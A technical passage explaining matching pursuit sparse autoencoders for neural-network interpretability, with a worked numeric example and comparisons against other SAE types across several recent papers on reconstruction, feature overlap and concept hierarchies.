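*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) replaces the encoder with matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, a companion paper, write out the steps:

1. Subtract the offset b from the activation. This gives the first remainder.
2. Multiply the remainder by every direction in the dictionary and choose the direction with the highest score.
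3. Add the score to that direction's coefficient.
4. Subtract the score times the direction from the remainder.
5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 4 is projection deflation of a single data point, since the same vector produces the score and gets subtracted. Gradient descent adjusts all the dictionary's directions together to make the final remainders small, so the dictionary doesn't come from deflation.

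Each round lowers the squared length of the remainder by the square of the score, so extra rounds never make the reconstruction worse. The new remainder is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, but not necessarily to earlier ones, for the same reason that overlapping projections don't commute.

Suppose the dictionary has two directions at 45 degrees, u = (1, 0) and v = (0.71, 0.71), and the activation is 2u + 1.41v = (3, 1):

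| Round | Direction | Score | Coefficients of u and v | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u | 3 | 3 and 0 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | v | 0.71 | 3 and 0.71 | (−0.5, 0.5) |
| 3 | u | −0.5 | 2.5 and 0.71 | (0, 0.5) |
| 4 | v | 0.35 | 2.5 and 1.06 | (−0.25, 0.25) |

The coefficient of u starts too high because it includes the part of v that overlaps with u. After round 2, the remainder is orthogonal to v but has a score of −0.5 on u, so the algorithm must lower u's coefficient. Further rounds approach the correct values, 2 and 1.41, without reaching them.

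Round 3 is possible only if the algorithm ranks scores by absolute value, as the original does. Costa and colleagues rank signed scores instead. After round 2, u scores −0.5 and v scores 0, so the algorithm chooses v, subtracts nothing and gets stuck at 3 and 0.71. Both 2025 papers cite the original proof that the remainder shrinks to whatever the dictionary can't express, but this example shows that the proof doesn't apply to signed scores. In a larger dictionary, a third direction close to (−0.71, 0.71) could be chosen only to correct the error from round 1.

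Later papers differ on whether to keep the sign. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) uses absolute values in its matching pursuit SAE. *Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026), which selects examples for prompts in a similar way, keeps the sign so that an example pointing the opposite way doesn't count as a good match.

Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects the coefficients by refitting them. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) describes how each round adds one direction and then recomputes the coefficients of all the chosen directions by least squares. The remainder is then orthogonal to every direction chosen so far. In the example, this gives coefficients of exactly 2 and 1.41 after two rounds. The refit uses the same joint formula that Camacho and colleagues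 use for scores, but applies it to one activation at a time.

### Reconstruction and overlap

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with four one-pass SAEs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With a dictionary of 1,000 directions, matching pursuit rebuilt the images more accurately at every number of active directions they tried. With ten active directions, it kept improving as the dictionary grew, while the other methods levelled off. It also used half as many parameters, because it has no separate encoder.

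*From Flat to Hierarchical* repeats the comparison on activations from four vision models (CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT), with 25 times as many directions as coordinates. Matching pursuit explained more of the variance in all four models with the same number of active directions. It can also run for a different number of rounds after training. On DINOv2, extra rounds kept reducing the error, while TopK SAEs often got worse when they used more directions than in training.

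Both papers measure overlap with the Babel function, which gives the largest sum of absolute cosines between one direction and any r others. Matching pursuit had more overlap than the one-pass SAEs across the whole dictionary, but less among directions active on the same input. This held for MNIST, the vision models and a small language model trained on simple stories.

The low overlap among active directions is weak evidence about the activations, because the subtraction tends to produce it, as in INLP. After the algorithm subtracts a direction, nearby directions can get only low scores. For two directions as close as warmth and empathy, the second one's score can be at most a third of the remainder's length. An SAE that has just selected warmth may therefore not select empathy, even if the reply contains both.

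### Conditional orthogonality

*From Flat to Hierarchical* presents an SAE designed for hierarchies of concepts, such as animals and specific kinds of animal. It assigns every concept to a level and calls a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if any two directions from different levels are orthogonal, even if directions on the same level overlap.

The idea comes from Park and colleagues, who found that in language models, a parent concept's vector tends to be orthogonal to the difference between a child's vector and the parent's. For example, let "animal" be (1, 0, 0), "dog" (1, 1, 0) and "cat" (1, 0.6, 0.8). Subtracting "animal" leaves what distinguishes each from animals in general, which is (0, 1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 0.6, 0.8) for "cat". Both differences are orthogonal to "animal", so specifying the kind of animal doesn't change the score for "animal". But the two differences have a cosine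 of 0.6 with each other, which might reflect shared traits such as fur.

This arrangement suits deflation because subtracting "animal" leaves the dog and cat parts intact. The overlap between dog and cat isn't a problem if each input contains only one of them, because the algorithm never has to subtract one to find the other. It would be a problem again in a picture of a dog and a cat together.

The paper tests this with 20 artificial concepts in 20 coordinates. Eleven are top-level concepts, and three of those have three children each. Every input contains one top-level concept and at most one of its children. The researchers varied the cosine between concepts with the same parent, treating the top-level concepts as one such group:

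- At cosines of 0 and 0.3, matching pursuit recovered the dictionary. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (which keep the highest scores across a batch of inputs) mixed parents into the directions for their children, a fault called feature absorption.
- Matryoshka SAEs, which must also rebuild activations from just the first part of their dictionary, sometimes avoided absorption but introduced negative overlaps between siblings.
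- At 0.6, matching pursuit recovered the overlaps only partly. At 0.9, every method did poorly, and matching pursuit tended to use one child direction per parent.

The test favours deflation because there are as many coordinates as concepts and the two concepts active together are always orthogonal. The stopping rules also differed, since matching pursuit could continue until almost nothing remained, while the other SAEs had to average 1.36 active directions per input. Merging a parent into its child uses one fewer active direction, so this limit may have caused some of the absorption.

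### Does the order follow concepts or size?

On MNIST, matching pursuit tended to choose directions that looked like whole digits first and pen strokes later. Costa and colleagues see this as a hint of hierarchy. But the algorithm always picks the highest-scoring direction first, and a whole digit covers more of the image than a stroke does. A general concept will come first only if it also has a large coefficient.

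In the 20-concept test, parents and children have coefficients from the same distribution, with a mean of 1.5, so a concept's level in the hierarchy doesn't predict the size of its coefficient. Given the correct dictionary, the algorithm should therefore choose the child before its parent about half the time. It still recovered the hierarchy, so its success can't depend on finding general concepts first.

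Choosing by size can also favour a direction that mixes two concepts. Suppose an activation contains "animal" and the dog part from the example above, each with a coefficient of 1. Each concept's direction scores 1, but a direction halfway between them scores 1.41 and rebuilds the whole activation in one round. Orthogonal matching pursuit would make the same choice, since refitting changes only the coefficients.

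In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this at a larger scale. They generated activations with 768 coordinates from 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in hierarchies, with an average of 34 active at a time. They trained SAEs with 4,096 directions on these activations. Matching pursuit explained the most variance but recovered the true features poorly. Of the SAEs, Matryoshka SAEs were best at detecting when a feature was active, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88. Supervised probes reached 0.974.

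Matching pursuit also explained more variance when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, although its directions matched the features less well. They conclude that it uses accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction. Part of the increase may simply come from the smaller space, since the 25 directions active at a time can span 10 percent of a space with 256 dimensions but less than 2 percent of one with 1,536.

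Chanin had seen the same split in a language model, Gemma-2-2b, in the 2025 post *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*. With about 85 or 265 active directions, the matching pursuit SAE reconstructed activations better than BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. But probes limited to 1 or 16 of its directions did worse across more than 140 data sets, and it showed more feature absorption. Some versions took about a day to train, versus about two hours for an ordinary SAE. Chanin calls the comparison preliminary, but its results match those of the larger synthetic test.

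Coefficient size may also explain why matching pursuit reconstructs language model activations so well. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, points out that greedy subtraction works best when the coefficients fall steeply in size, because the algorithm can remove the largest ones before they distort the rest. Vompa found this pattern in Qwen3-4B, which has a few extremely large coefficients, and a flatter one in CLIP. However, these coefficients come from trained SAEs, and matching pursuit favours steep declines.

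Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, asked whether training an SAE again gives the same result. They matched up the directions from different runs and compared both the directions and their coefficients. The table combines their results with Vompa's:

| Measure | TopK | Matching pursuit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained, CLIP | 0.700 | 0.762 | Vompa |
| Increase in prediction loss with rebuilt activations, Qwen3-4B (lower is better) | 0.100 | 0.041 | Vompa |
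| AUROC of the best single direction, Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.67 | Choi and colleagues |
| AUROC of the best single direction, GPT-2 Small | 0.75 | 0.67 | Choi and colleagues |
| Cosine of matched directions between runs, CLIP | 0.558 | 0.694 | Choi and colleagues |
| Correlation of their coefficients between runs, CLIP | 0.499 | 0.276 | Choi and colleagues |

The last two rows show that two runs of matching pursuit find fairly similar directions but use them on different inputs. Greedy choice could cause this, because when two overlapping directions have nearly the same score, a tiny difference decides which one comes first, and that changes every later remainder. Another possible cause is that Choi and colleagues trained with 10 or 32 rounds but tested with about 128 active directions. On the vision models, matching pursuit's best single directions were about as good as those of other SAEs,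 so its weakness as a detector was specific to the language models.

Their own method estimates all the coefficients together, then refits the nonzero ones. On CLIP, agreement between runs was 0.780 for directions and 0.744 for coefficients. In a simpler version for Pythia-160M, adding the refit raised agreement from 0.29 to 0.84 for directions and from 0.17 to 0.73 for coefficients. On CLIP, the refit hardly changed either figure.

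If concepts should be extracted in hierarchical order, researchers can build the hierarchy into the search. Nguyen and colleagues use a dictionary of differences between child and parent concepts, and look for a path from general to specific, such as animal, mammal, cat. An unrestricted search can select "vehicle" as part of the explanation for a picture of a cat. They report that the guided search reliably recovered hierarchical concepts where standard sparse coding did not, and that it also identified concepts more accurately on real images. The method needs a hierarchy to start from, though researchers can construct one if none exists. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) instead learn the hierarchy during training, by constraining when parent and child directions are active and how they contribute to the reconstruction.
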